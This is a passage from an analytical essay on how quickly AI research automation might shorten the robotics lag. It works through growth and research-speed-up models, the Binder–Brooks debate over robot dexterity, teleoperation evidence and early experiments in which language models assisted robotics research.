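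The result depends heavily on the elasticity. METR reports that the AI Futures Model uses a median substitution parameter of −0.15 between labor and computing power, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87. The table applies this elasticity and the other two to robotics, with P constant, λ at 0.75 and γ at 0.7.

| Increase in cognitive labor | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.87 | Elasticity 0.5 |
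|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.35 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 11 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 38 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | About 410 | 2.5 |

For AI software, METR doubts that choosing 1 or 0.87 matters much, because the balance between labor and computing shifts only 10- to 100-fold over the period it studies. The first two rows support this. But the difference between 0.87 and 0.5 is large even at a hundredfold increase, and the 0.5 is illustrative rather than measured. Anyone who predicts that AI will speed up robotics tenfold is implicitly rejecting 0.5, unless they also expect much more testing.

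MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the possibility that some research steps have to happen one after another. AI researchers first do the work that can be split among many of them, and eventually little is left except waiting for the next experiment. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. Starting from today's λ of 0.75, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 to the speed-up. A hundred times the effort gives a speed-up of about 4.5, and ten million times gives 13. The speed-up has no theoretical ceiling, but the returns become so small that it is limited in practice.

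They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that fast progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in fields like particle physics, where research has to wait for machines. This reason doesn't apply to the robotics lag, because a breakthrough in mathematics raises average progress without producing a working robot hand. Their other arguments, about simulation and better use of equipment, are more relevant.

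### More testing, or less need for it

Extra hardware is very valuable in the poor-substitutes case. With a hundred times as much thinking, increasing P tenfold raises the speed-up from 2.4 to about 12. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same increase raises it only from 11 to 19. If testing is the bottleneck, a company with plenty of AI researchers should spend its next dollar on test robots.

A larger test fleet seems feasible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year were being produced in early 2025, so a lab could buy hundreds without waiting for new factories. Supporting the robots may be harder than buying them, because they need space, spare parts, and people to repair them and put objects back in place after each trial. AI could direct displaced office workers in these jobs. Robots could later do some of this work, including testing other robots.

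Simulation reduces the need for physical tests. A simulated robot can practice in thousands of kitchens at once, at whatever speed the computers allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse list robotics among the fields where good simulations could often replace experiments. If simulation replaced half of the physical testing in the formula, the weight on P would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the ceiling would rise from 2.5 to about 4.1. If it replaced nine-tenths, the ceiling would be about 14. Progress would then depend on how accurately simulators model slippery objects, soft materials and worn parts, and engineers need real measurements to check that accuracy.

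AI might also choose better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer the common objection that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, it can't speed up research more than tenfold. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Research could still go more than twice as fast, because researchers would learn more from each experiment.

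They also asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare a company staffed only by its best researchers with one staffed by median researchers. The median answer was that the first would progress about six times as fast, with a factor of about three coming from the choice of experiments. If AI made robot tests three times as informative, P would in effect triple, and the ceiling would rise from 2.5 to 5.6. But the sample is small, and the respondents work on software. In robotics, the best researchers may have less of an advantage if everyone already knows what data to collect, such as a million grasps by a gripper.

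The gains from simulation, larger fleets and better experiments probably overlap, so multiplying them could overstate the total. A good simulator, for example, already rules out many bad designs, which leaves less for better judgment to add. When Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the separate ways an AI researcher would help with AI software and multiplied them, they got a speed-up of 417. Two methods based on surveys gave about 25, and they used the lower figure because 417 seemed too high.

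### Reliability learned in the field

The most serious objection to a high speed-up is that robots have to become reliable in the places where people use them. Waymo, for example, took a long time to go from 99% to 99.99% reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If each task takes ten minutes, a hundred robots can do that in 50 hours. A large fleet can therefore measure reliability quickly on tasks the lab already knows about.

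Homes and workplaces also present situations that nobody thought to test in the lab. A robot that folds towels perfectly in the lab may later be given a wet one, a torn one or one with a phone inside. Engineers find many of these cases only after customers start using the robots, but customers may not want robots that still make mistakes. Some faults also appear only with age, so running a thousand new robots for a year won't reveal the faults that take longer than a year to develop.

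*Android Dreams*, a fictional scenario, describes how companies might get through this period. Its robots start with narrow jobs such as folding hotel towels, and human workers step in when one gets stuck or breaks down. The robots' speed rises from 80% to 90% and then 95% of human speed as the company encounters more variations of the same few jobs. The story isn't evidence of how long this would take, but it illustrates how a company could get around the shortage of tests by using paying customers' sites as test sites, so that P grows with sales.

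The need for field learning therefore slows research most at the beginning, when few robots are in use. It would make the design lag depend on how quickly companies can sell imperfect robots, and so partly on investment. It also makes design and production harder to separate, because a company has to build many robots before it can finish designing them.

### A fixed lag inside the research model

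New research effort may also take time to have any effect. A lab has to order equipment and build test sites before a larger workforce can be fully productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a fixed lag of a few years before additional AI research effort produces technological progress. They note that this lag would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

If F is the length of this wait and research continues at the human-only pace in the meantime, the design lag becomes

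design lag = F + (H − F) / s

With 20 human-only years and a speed-up of 11, a three-year wait increases the design lag from 1.8 years to about 4.5. With a speed-up of 2.4, it increases the lag from 8.3 years to about 10. The wait adds less time when the speed-up is smaller because human-paced research during those three years is then closer in pace to the research that follows.

Forecasters of AI software have begun to include similar waits. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began to account for the time it takes to train a new model before developers can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of its forecasters also makes the takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of simulations, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. In robotics, F could easily be longer than six months, and no speed-up can bring the design lag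 below F.

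## Investment and feedback between AI, hardware and robotics

In the research equation, the modeler sets how much cognitive labor goes into robotics. A model can also include what determines that amount. Better AI supplies more researchers, higher output pays for more research, and progress in one technology helps another. For example, better chips let the same data center run more AI engineers.

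In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model all three links to find the point at which growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling down. The part most relevant to the robotics lag is how research labor changes before that point.

### Following one percent around the loop

The model has one sector that makes goods and services (Y) and three research sectors: software (S), hardware (H) and general technology (A), which covers everything else that makes the economy more productive. "Hardware" means computer chips. The model has no robotics sector. Growth is explosive if

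f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI has taken over. Each β measures diminishing returns in its field of research, as in the single-technology equation with λ = 1. Capital's share of income, α, is roughly a third in rich economies.

The terms are easier to understand if one follows an extra 1% of AI labor through the economy while the number of people stays the same:

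- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent. Software then improves until diminishing returns have used up the extra effort, which leaves it f_S/β_S percent better.
- Chips improve by f_H/β_H percent for the same reason.
- Goods production rises by f_Y percent, once the economy has reinvested part of the gain in buildings and machines.
- General technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. Reinvestment multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1 − α), or about 1.5.

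Better software and better chips increase AI labor directly, which is the technological feedback channel. Higher output increases it indirectly because it funds more computers to run AI researchers, which is the economic channel. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of feedback adds more AI labor than the last.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate the model and find that fairly little automation is enough. Their thresholds are consistent with β values of 0.2 for chips, about 1 for software and 3.1 for general technology.

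| AI does a share f of the tasks in | Left side of the condition | Explosive growth above |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research alone | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | About 17% |
| All sectors, including goods production | About 7.5f | About 13% |

The thresholds are low mostly because of chips. With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip quality takes only about 15% more research than the one before, whereas each doubling of general technology takes more than eight times as much as the one before. If chips became as hard to improve as software, the 17% threshold would rise to 50%. The low thresholds therefore assume that chip research stays as productive as it was in the past.

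The same paper simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, with the speed of AI progress set to match recent trends. In this simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, which economists call a singularity. With the values above, software research contributes 1 to the left side of the condition and everything else contributes about 0.3.

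No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result is best read as very fast growth until something outside the model limits it. Oddly, people still do 95% of the work in goods production when output becomes infinite. The condition allows this because it treats AI labor as a fairly good substitute for everything else. Under the same assumption, a robotics lab could work 1,400 times faster without buying any test robots.

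### Where robots would enter

A modeler could add robotics as another research sector, with its own share of tasks automated, f_R, and its own diminishing returns, β_R. If AI labor grows at a steady rate, robotics technology eventually improves at f_R/β_R times that rate. With AI labor growing 50% a year and AI doing half the tasks in robotics research, a tenfold improvement in robots would take about 2 years if robots are as easy to improve as chips, 9 years if they are as easy to improve as software, and 29 years if they are as easy to improve as technology in general.

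The robotics lag would now depend on progress outside robotics. A better chip design would shorten it, even if the assumptions about robots stayed the same, because it would increase the number of AIs doing robotics research.

But adding the sector alone wouldn't strengthen the loop. Better robots help AI improve only if they do some of the necessary work, such as wiring data centers or handling equipment in a chip laboratory. So robots would also have to raise the automated shares, above all f_Y. Several economists use a rough split in which about half of what employers pay for labor goes to cognitive work. If that's right, AI confined to computers can raise f_Y only to about 0.5. Robots could raise it to 1. The first term would then meet the threshold, and any further progress in technology would make growth explosive.

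In this calibration, growth explodes long before that, so when robots arrive hardly affects whether the explosion happens. Economists who think unautomated work holds back everything else conclude nearly the opposite.

### How much the last tasks hold back

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also models a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. But tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3, so the scarcest tasks, which the paper calls "weak links", constrain output.

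A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP. Infinitely productive AI would then raise GDP by just under a fifth.

| Share of GDP that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
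|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The 5% row is relevant to the six-year simulation. With an elasticity of 0.3, taking over 5% of goods production adds only about 2% to GDP, however good the AI becomes, which would provide very little extra money for research.

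Jones has since used a larger share for cognitive work. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19% even if that labor made up half of all inputs. The formula gives the same figure with an elasticity of 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in past decades. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each was automated at different dates. For all private business, they put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From these shares and data on output and pay, they infer that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the tasks each performed. In the computer industry, the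 gap was 9.5 points.

They then simulate two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the share of tasks people do, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of the feedback loop (above 1 is explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
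| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The first row comes closest to a robotics lag. At those starting rates, the share of tasks left to people would halve in about 41 years in the slow case and 17 years in the fast one. Automation speeds up later in both simulations, so halving would take less time than this. These figures aren't estimates of D, because the model doesn't separate manual tasks from others. But Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for decades, including rewiring a renovated building.

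The historical estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement", and if automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between versions. With an elasticity of 0.5, the January 2026 version forecast income 19% above trend in 2060, and the March version forecast 13%. By May the figure was 15% in Jones's (2026) slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and growth in the fast case had risen to 13% a year by 2040. The fast case is quite sensitive, though the slow case has changed little.

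Two assumptions limit how useful Jones and Tonetti's model is for studying robots. Research needs as much manual work as the rest of the economy does, as in the model by Korinek, Jones and colleagues. The model also fixes the relative difficulty of tasks in advance. New ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage, so researchers can't concentrate on a task such as plumbing when its workers become expensive. Higher wages do make firms adopt existing machines sooner.

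Even so, automation in the model speeds up a lot when research improves. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti raised research productivity by a one-time 25%, and after 20 years income per person was 22% above trend instead of 4%. AI that made robotics researchers ten times as productive would be a much larger change.

### The growth debate as a debate about robots

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones and Tonetti, argues that nearly all of the disagreement about growth comes from different expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects machines that can do general manual labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post interprets the slow calibration as implying that such machines won't arrive until the 2040s or later. It also argues that the elasticity between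 tasks matters much less once people are no longer the weak link.

This is right about the structure of the model, since growth does explode in the version where machines eventually take over every task. The post's evidence for 2030 is weaker. It cites rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks, asserts that the pattern extends to physical tasks, and treats the remaining hardware problems as ordinary engineering, which can still take a long time. Jones's slides give the example of self-driving cars, noting that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

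Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks that may need people for decades includes comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports. The post's stronger point is that an economy could build factories and power plants very quickly without automating any of these. But in Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers eventually limits the output of steel. If the essential tasks are mainly those needed to build and run more machines, the lag that matters for growth ends well before robots can do everything.

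Davidson and colleagues have a different answer to the problem of weak links. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. When tasks are poor substitutes, AI's contribution depends on its share of costs, which falls as AI gets cheaper. For example, suppose AI does half the tasks in some field, at the same cost per task as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. If AI then becomes ten times cheaper, its share of costs drops from 50% to 17%. To get back to 50%, AI would have to do 83% of the tasks. After another tenfold fall in price, it would have to do 96%.

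This seems possible in software research, because people do nearly all of the work at computers, but not in goods production with AI alone. Once AI has taken over the cognitive half of the work, its share of tasks can't rise further until robots can do some of the rest. So the reply works well for software but much less well for the economy as a whole, unless the robotics lag is short.

This suggests that in the years after T, AI researchers could multiply very quickly while GDP grows much more slowly. If a robotics lab's budget followed GDP, the lab would then have far more thinking available but only somewhat more money for test equipment. In the poor-substitutes version of the research equation, a hundred times as much thinking with 32% more equipment (the GDP gain in the extreme 2030 scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues) makes research about 3 times faster. At that rate, 20 human-only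 years take 6.7 years. With ten times as much equipment, they take 1.7 years.

However, robotics budgets can grow faster than GDP. A country that spends a thousandth of its income on robotics research can increase that spending tenfold by redirecting less than 1% of its income. Investors would fund the increase if they expected the robots to be profitable.

### Money that arrives before the robots work

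A robot body is worth little without software to control it. An arm that can only repeat one programmed motion is useful in a few factories, while the same arm with a capable AI could work in kitchens, warehouses and hospitals. Progress in AI therefore raises the expected return on motors, hands and sensors, even if the bodies haven't improved. A shortage of manual workers raises the return further, because the labor each robot replaces is more expensive. Jones makes the general point in the slides that weak links are scarce, so whoever supplies them earns high returns.

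Investors can act on these returns years in advance. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion now on developing a robot hand, with a 30% chance of success, and that a successful hand would be worth $10 billion on the day it is ready to sell. If the company expects to wait 20 years for that day and discounts future income at 10% a year, the project is worth about $450 million today, so the company turns it down. If progress in AI convinces the company that the wait will be only 8 years, the project is worth $1.4 billion, and the company funds it even though robots have not yet improved.

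That spending shortens the lag. Suppose cognitive automation is 5 years away and robotics needs 20 human-only years of research. Without extra money, 15 of those years would remain at T. If investors double research effort in the meantime, and λ is 0.75, engineers complete about 8.4 years of research in the 5 calendar years, which leaves 11.6. With an AI speed-up of 2.4 after T, the extra money shortens the design lag by about 1.4 years. With a speed-up of 11, it saves only about four months. Early investment is therefore most valuable if AI speeds up robotics research less than people hoped.

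A model with a fixed lag leaves all of this out. An AI breakthrough that surprised everyone would probably lead to a longer robotics lag than an identical one that investors had long expected. To include this effect, a model has to represent expectations as well as current output. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't, because research in it always receives the same share of GDP.

AI progress can also delay investment in robotics. If a company expects AI researchers to be far cheaper in five years, it may be better off waiting than hiring expensive engineers now. This applies mainly to desk work. Test sites, records of robots handling real objects, and experience running a fleet take years to build up, and cheap AI labor won't supply them quickly, so a company that plans to leave the desk work to AI still has reason to start on them early. Data centers also compete with robotics for funding,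 so if computing earns a higher return for several years, faster AI progress could draw money away from robotics at first.

Doubling the money may not double the research, because experienced robotics engineers are scarce and, in the short run, part of any new funding goes into higher salaries for them. Investors can also be wrong about when robots will work. If early products disappoint, funding may collapse before AI is good enough to help, and laboratories may break up teams they would need a few years later. A model in which expectations only bring money forward would leave this out, and would make the lag look shorter and more predictable than it is likely to be.

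## How much robotics is left to invent

The design lag is H / s, where H is how much research remains and s is how much AI speeds it up. Nobody has measured H for robotics, and informed people disagree widely about its size.

Binder argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that little is left to invent, because existing machines could physically do most of what industry needs and the rest is mostly engineering that companies can finish while building robots. Binder also expects AI that can do remote work to be able to operate robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks human-like dexterity is still far away, and that the best-known humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data to achieve it.

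### From remote work to robot control

Binder's starting point is that people usually become passable at operating an unfamiliar machine within hours and proficient within months. An AI that can learn any remote job should be able to do the same, and developers could then copy the skill to every other machine of that type.

Binder considers quick, fine control of motion and force the hardest case, because the large models that supply judgment are too slow to adjust a grip many times a second. Developers can put a faster controller underneath the large model. Most grasps also last only a second or two, so developers can run enormous numbers of practice grasps on a fleet of arms or in a simulator.

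This is convincing for cranes and excavators, which people already operate through levers and screens, but less so for hands. An AI could do accounting and legal work while taking several seconds over each decision, but that ability would not help it catch a slipping glass. It could probably help engineers build a controller that is fast enough, but that work is robotics research, so it belongs in H.

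### Sorting the work

To find out which physical jobs matter, Binder uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces the human labor with chips and robots, then works out what an economy would look like if it used its output to expand itself. It would mostly make machinery, electrical equipment, computers and buildings, and would need almost none of the work that waiters, teachers or doctors do.

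Binder then breaks the remaining occupations into activities using O*NET, a US government database of what workers do in each job, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it. The table shows the result, with manual work split by where it takes place.

| Kind of work | Share of labor | How Binder expects machines to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | About 53% | AI on a computer |
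| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Reading instruments, measuring, inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled robots |
| Manual work outdoors | About 11% | Rugged new machines with arms |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly humanoid robots, and equipment that is easier to service |

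Manual work makes up 33% of the total. Factories account for half of that, outdoor work for 32% and repair for 18%.

Factory work looks easiest to automate because engineers can remove variation from the building. Robot arms have been strong and precise for decades, but programming one for a new job and fitting it into a production line costs several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see the parts and plan the motions would remove much of that cost. Repair looks hardest because every breakdown is different and the broken part may be hard to reach.

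The employment figures are official data, but the sorting and nearly everything in the last column are judgments. For construction, Binder says a rigorous approach would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and acknowledges not having done so. Binder also guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at "a few percent" of tasks. If that means 3% of all labor, it is about a tenth of the manual work, or half as much labor as the repair category. So even this optimistic guess is compatible with failing to automate much of repair.

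Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks from the same O*NET database on features such as how much unspoken know-how they require and how much data exists about them. Maintenance, agriculture and construction scored as the least exposed to automation. This agrees with Binder about repair, but Binder is more hopeful about construction, where much of the remaining manual work is coarse and heavy.

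The percentages also assume that companies can separate the tasks within a job. An electrician who spends half the day on drawings and paperwork still has to be on site for the other half. With AI doing the paperwork, companies would need fewer electricians only if the remaining ones could spend their whole day on wiring.

The choice of industries matters even more. Binder asks what a growing industrial economy needs, but physical automation also includes bathing patients and cooking in restaurants. H could therefore be small for Binder's list but large for all manual work.

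### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, can show what the robot's body is capable of even when its software is poor. If someone can load a dishwasher through a robot's cameras and arms, the body is good enough for that job, and the missing part is control. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake makes this argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), saying that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in charge.

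The test suits the robotics lag well because, if teleoperation counts as remote work, AI can do the human operator's job by T.

Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with teleoperated manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used teleoperated machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. More recently, remote operators have used humanoid robots to fold laundry and cook a steak dinner, although slowly and clumsily.

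A failure proves much less than a success, because the interface may be to blame. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared control systems on the same five-fingered robot hand in seven tasks, including turning a screwdriver and replacing a light bulb. Operators succeeded in 0% to 6% of trials on average with three earlier systems, and in 75% with a new one. The earlier results alone might have suggested that the hand was the problem.

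However, the new system controls much of the finger movement. The operator shows where the fingertips and the object should go, and a controller trained in simulation computes the movements needed to get them there. The controller has to be trained separately for each object. So the experiment shows that the hand was capable, but that a human brain alone couldn't make full use of it.

Other experiments also show how much the interface matters. In *DexDirect* (2026), participants had the same amount of time with each of three interfaces and recorded 481 successful demonstrations with the best and 28 with the worst. Nobody could wipe a whiteboard with the worst interface, because they couldn't keep steady pressure on the board.

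Sometimes nobody can tell why a robot failed at a task. In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of a robot hand on 18 tasks. None could reliably keep turning an object that would drop if the fingers lost contact. The researchers note that the scores reflect the hand, the interface and the operator together, so any of them could have caused the failure.

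### What a successful demonstration leaves open

A successful demonstration shows that a robot can do one task at one speed and level of force. The household videos don't show robots digging or using power tools. Binder thinks this is because companies are designing for homes, where safety matters more than strength. He notes that some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms. Those arms are bolted to the floor, however, and Binder concedes that no actuator yet combines strength, precision and compliance as well as a human arm does.

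Speed is a separate problem. In *Flash ALOHA* (2026), operators who controlled a robot by moving a matching set of arms couldn't get it to toss and catch an object. Software trained on operators' slow demonstrations performed much worse when the researchers sped it up.

A short video is also weak evidence of durability. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. In Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, Tyler Habowski, co-founder of the robot-hand maker Kyber Labs, says that "literally zero" robot hands are doing routine work. The lack of adoption is partly a software problem.

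Reliability can also vary from one machine to the next. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a trained system inserted a pipe in 93% of trials on one robot but in 10% on a second robot of the same model. A human operator would probably have adjusted to the second robot, so the drop is evidence of a weakness in today's software more than in the robot's body. A good demonstration on one robot is still weak evidence that the system would work on a thousand.

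Jenny Read, a program director at the UK research funder ARIA, rejects the teleoperation test. In *Robotic Dexterity* (2024), Read argues that the human brain can adapt to bad hardware, which makes the hardware look better than it is. Read expects AI to improve dexterity only to a limited extent unless robots' bodies improve too.

This is a good objection to using the test on today's robots. It is somewhat weaker after T, because AI could work around bad hardware as well. But a teleoperated demonstration gives no evidence about cost, which would still be a problem because a clumsy body needs more computing for each task and may still be slow.

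### Brooks on touch

Brooks has built robots for decades and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of them to factories. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues against the plan to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people working and then put them into existing jobs without changing how the work is done. He calls the idea that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

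Supporters of the plan point to speech recognition, image labeling and language models, where learning from huge amounts of data beat hand-written rules. Brooks replies that engineers first had to get the data into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what listeners need. Image systems use networks that can recognize a cat anywhere in a picture. People had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and images, but have no comparable technology for touch.

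Touch also carries a lot of information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long. Brooks has visited more than 100 factories and says that millions of workers do tasks of about this difficulty all day.

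Several other roboticists share part of this view. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, lists what teleoperated training data lacks. Operators get no good sense of touch or of the forces at the robot's wrist, and Holson guesses from videos that robots are precise only to within one to three centimeters. That is enough for folding towels but not for most assembly work.

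Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that useful autonomous humanoids will have to control force directly as well as position. Many robots avoid the problem by moving slowly, so that their mistakes do less damage. But most of the experts in the article expect better sensors, hands and software to be enough, without breakthroughs such as artificial muscles. They agree with Brooks about what is missing but seem to expect useful humanoids sooner than he does.

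Recent experiments support the claim that force matters. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026), information about contact forces raised a system's average success rate from 35% to 47%. The experiments also suggest that the data shortage may be easier to fix than Brooks expects. *TouchBridge* (2026) used touch data to convert demonstrations by human hands into robot training data. Robots trained on the converted data succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for robots trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations, which take much longer to collect.

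### Which of Binder's replies survive

Binder agrees that robot hands are far less capable than human ones but thinks this hardly matters for industry. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. People with numb fingertips can still pick up a full glass.

A commenter on Brooks's essay raised a similar example, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work and nursing demand. People without arms can lead full lives too, but they couldn't do most factory jobs unless someone reorganized the work. Brooks also notes that the woman with the matches could still feel forces through her muscles, so the experiment removed only part of her feedback. Binder's examples show that people can do a lot with poor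 hands, but they don't show that a machine could do the same tasks as fast as a job requires.

Slowness might matter less for a robot that can work around the clock. A 168-hour week is about four times a 40-hour working week, so a robot at a quarter of human speed could match one worker's weekly output. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of the speed, it would take about 24 weeks, which is still a good investment if its hands last that long. Durability may therefore matter more than dexterity for many jobs. Slow robots remain a poor fit for assembly lines and urgent repairs.

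Binder's best reply is that companies can change the work. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a screwdriver if engineers mount the screwdriver on its arm. Automatic stations already drive screws and detect crossed threads from the resistance. New equipment can have self-aligning connectors. A robot can also replace a whole faulty module so that another machine can repair it on a bench.

Brooks's argument is about robots that fit into jobs as they are, so it doesn't rule out redesigning the work to suit robots. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots in 15 years, taking different forms for different jobs, many with wheels, simple grippers and extra sensors. Binder imagines something quite similar. Redesign also suits an AI workforce, because designing a better connector mostly takes thinking, while developing a durable artificial fingertip takes years of physical tests.

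Redesign helps least with old buildings and machines, which have fasteners inside cabinets and connectors behind flanges, where a mechanic works by feel. Binder calls this the stubborn case, and it closely resembles Brooks's example of reaching into a bag to find something without looking. Routing floppy cables through a wire harness is another hard case, even in factories. Binder expects people to keep doing some of this work for a while and some old equipment to be scrapped. That is a reasonable answer for an economy that is mostly building new factories, but a less satisfying one for work on existing homes, such as rewiring a 1950s house.

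Brooks is probably right about the general-purpose humanoid, and Binder is probably right that industry can grow a great deal without one. Neither shows how long the remaining engineering would take. Brooks points to 65 years of slow progress on robot hands, which could mean that the problem is very hard, or that nobody had much reason to perfect a hand while no software could use it.

### What this means for the models

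In a fixed-lag model, the modeler's view of how much robotics is left to invent directly affects the lag, D. If Binder is right, design work adds little to D, because engineers can improve the robots during a buildout that takes several years anyway. For example, if the remaining design work takes four years and the buildout takes five, doing both at once would make D close to five years instead of nine. This works only if the first robots are useful enough to be worth building.

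A fixed D ignores the work that engineers finish before T, and that work matters most when little is left to invent. If robotics needs three more years of research by humans alone and T is ten years away, the design lag is zero.

In a research model, the speed-up from AI matters more when more research is left to do. If three years of human-only research remain at T, a speed-up of 2.4 gives a design lag of 15 months and a speed-up of 11 gives about three months. If 40 years remain, the same speed-ups give lags of about 17 years and 3.6 years. Someone who agrees with Binder can therefore be quite wrong about how much AI speeds up research and still get roughly the right date.

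H and s are also negatively correlated. If much of the remaining problem is touch and durability, as Brooks believes, the research needs slow physical tests, so H is large and s is small. If the remaining problem is mostly redesign, H is small and s is large. Choosing the two independently therefore gives too little weight to very short and very long lags.

Brooks forecasts that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His essay doesn't consider AI taking over the research, so the forecast is better evidence about H than about D. If the remaining work would take humans alone ten years, the design lag would be about four years at the lower speed-up and 11 months at the higher one.

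Both structures usually treat manual work as one block, which fits this evidence poorly. A task-based model could give factory, outdoor and repair work separate values of H. The factory and outdoor values matter most for industrial growth, since those two kinds of work make up 82% of the manual work on Binder's list. Modeling the wages of electricians and mechanics requires the repair value, which Binder is least sure about.

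## How far AI already speeds up robotics research

Speed-ups such as 2.4x and 11x come from equations whose parameters economists estimated outside robotics. Since 2025, a few experiments have measured more directly how much AI helps with robotics research.

Most news about AI and robots concerns AI as the robot's controller, for example steering an arm to fold a shirt. The speed-up, s, can be measured only from results where AI acts as a researcher, for example by rewriting the training code, running trials and producing a better shirt-folding program. Better controllers instead reduce the human-only years, H, because they leave less to invent.

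In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models as robot controllers and as robotics researchers. When controlling a simulated arm, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. As researchers, they had four hours to train a policy (the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) for a legged robot, and they chose the reward and the network design themselves. Newer models generally trained better policies, but none got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. These scores rank the models, but calculating a speed-up also requires knowing how long the same work takes people.

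### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) timed people programming a robot with and without AI. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. That team took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished.

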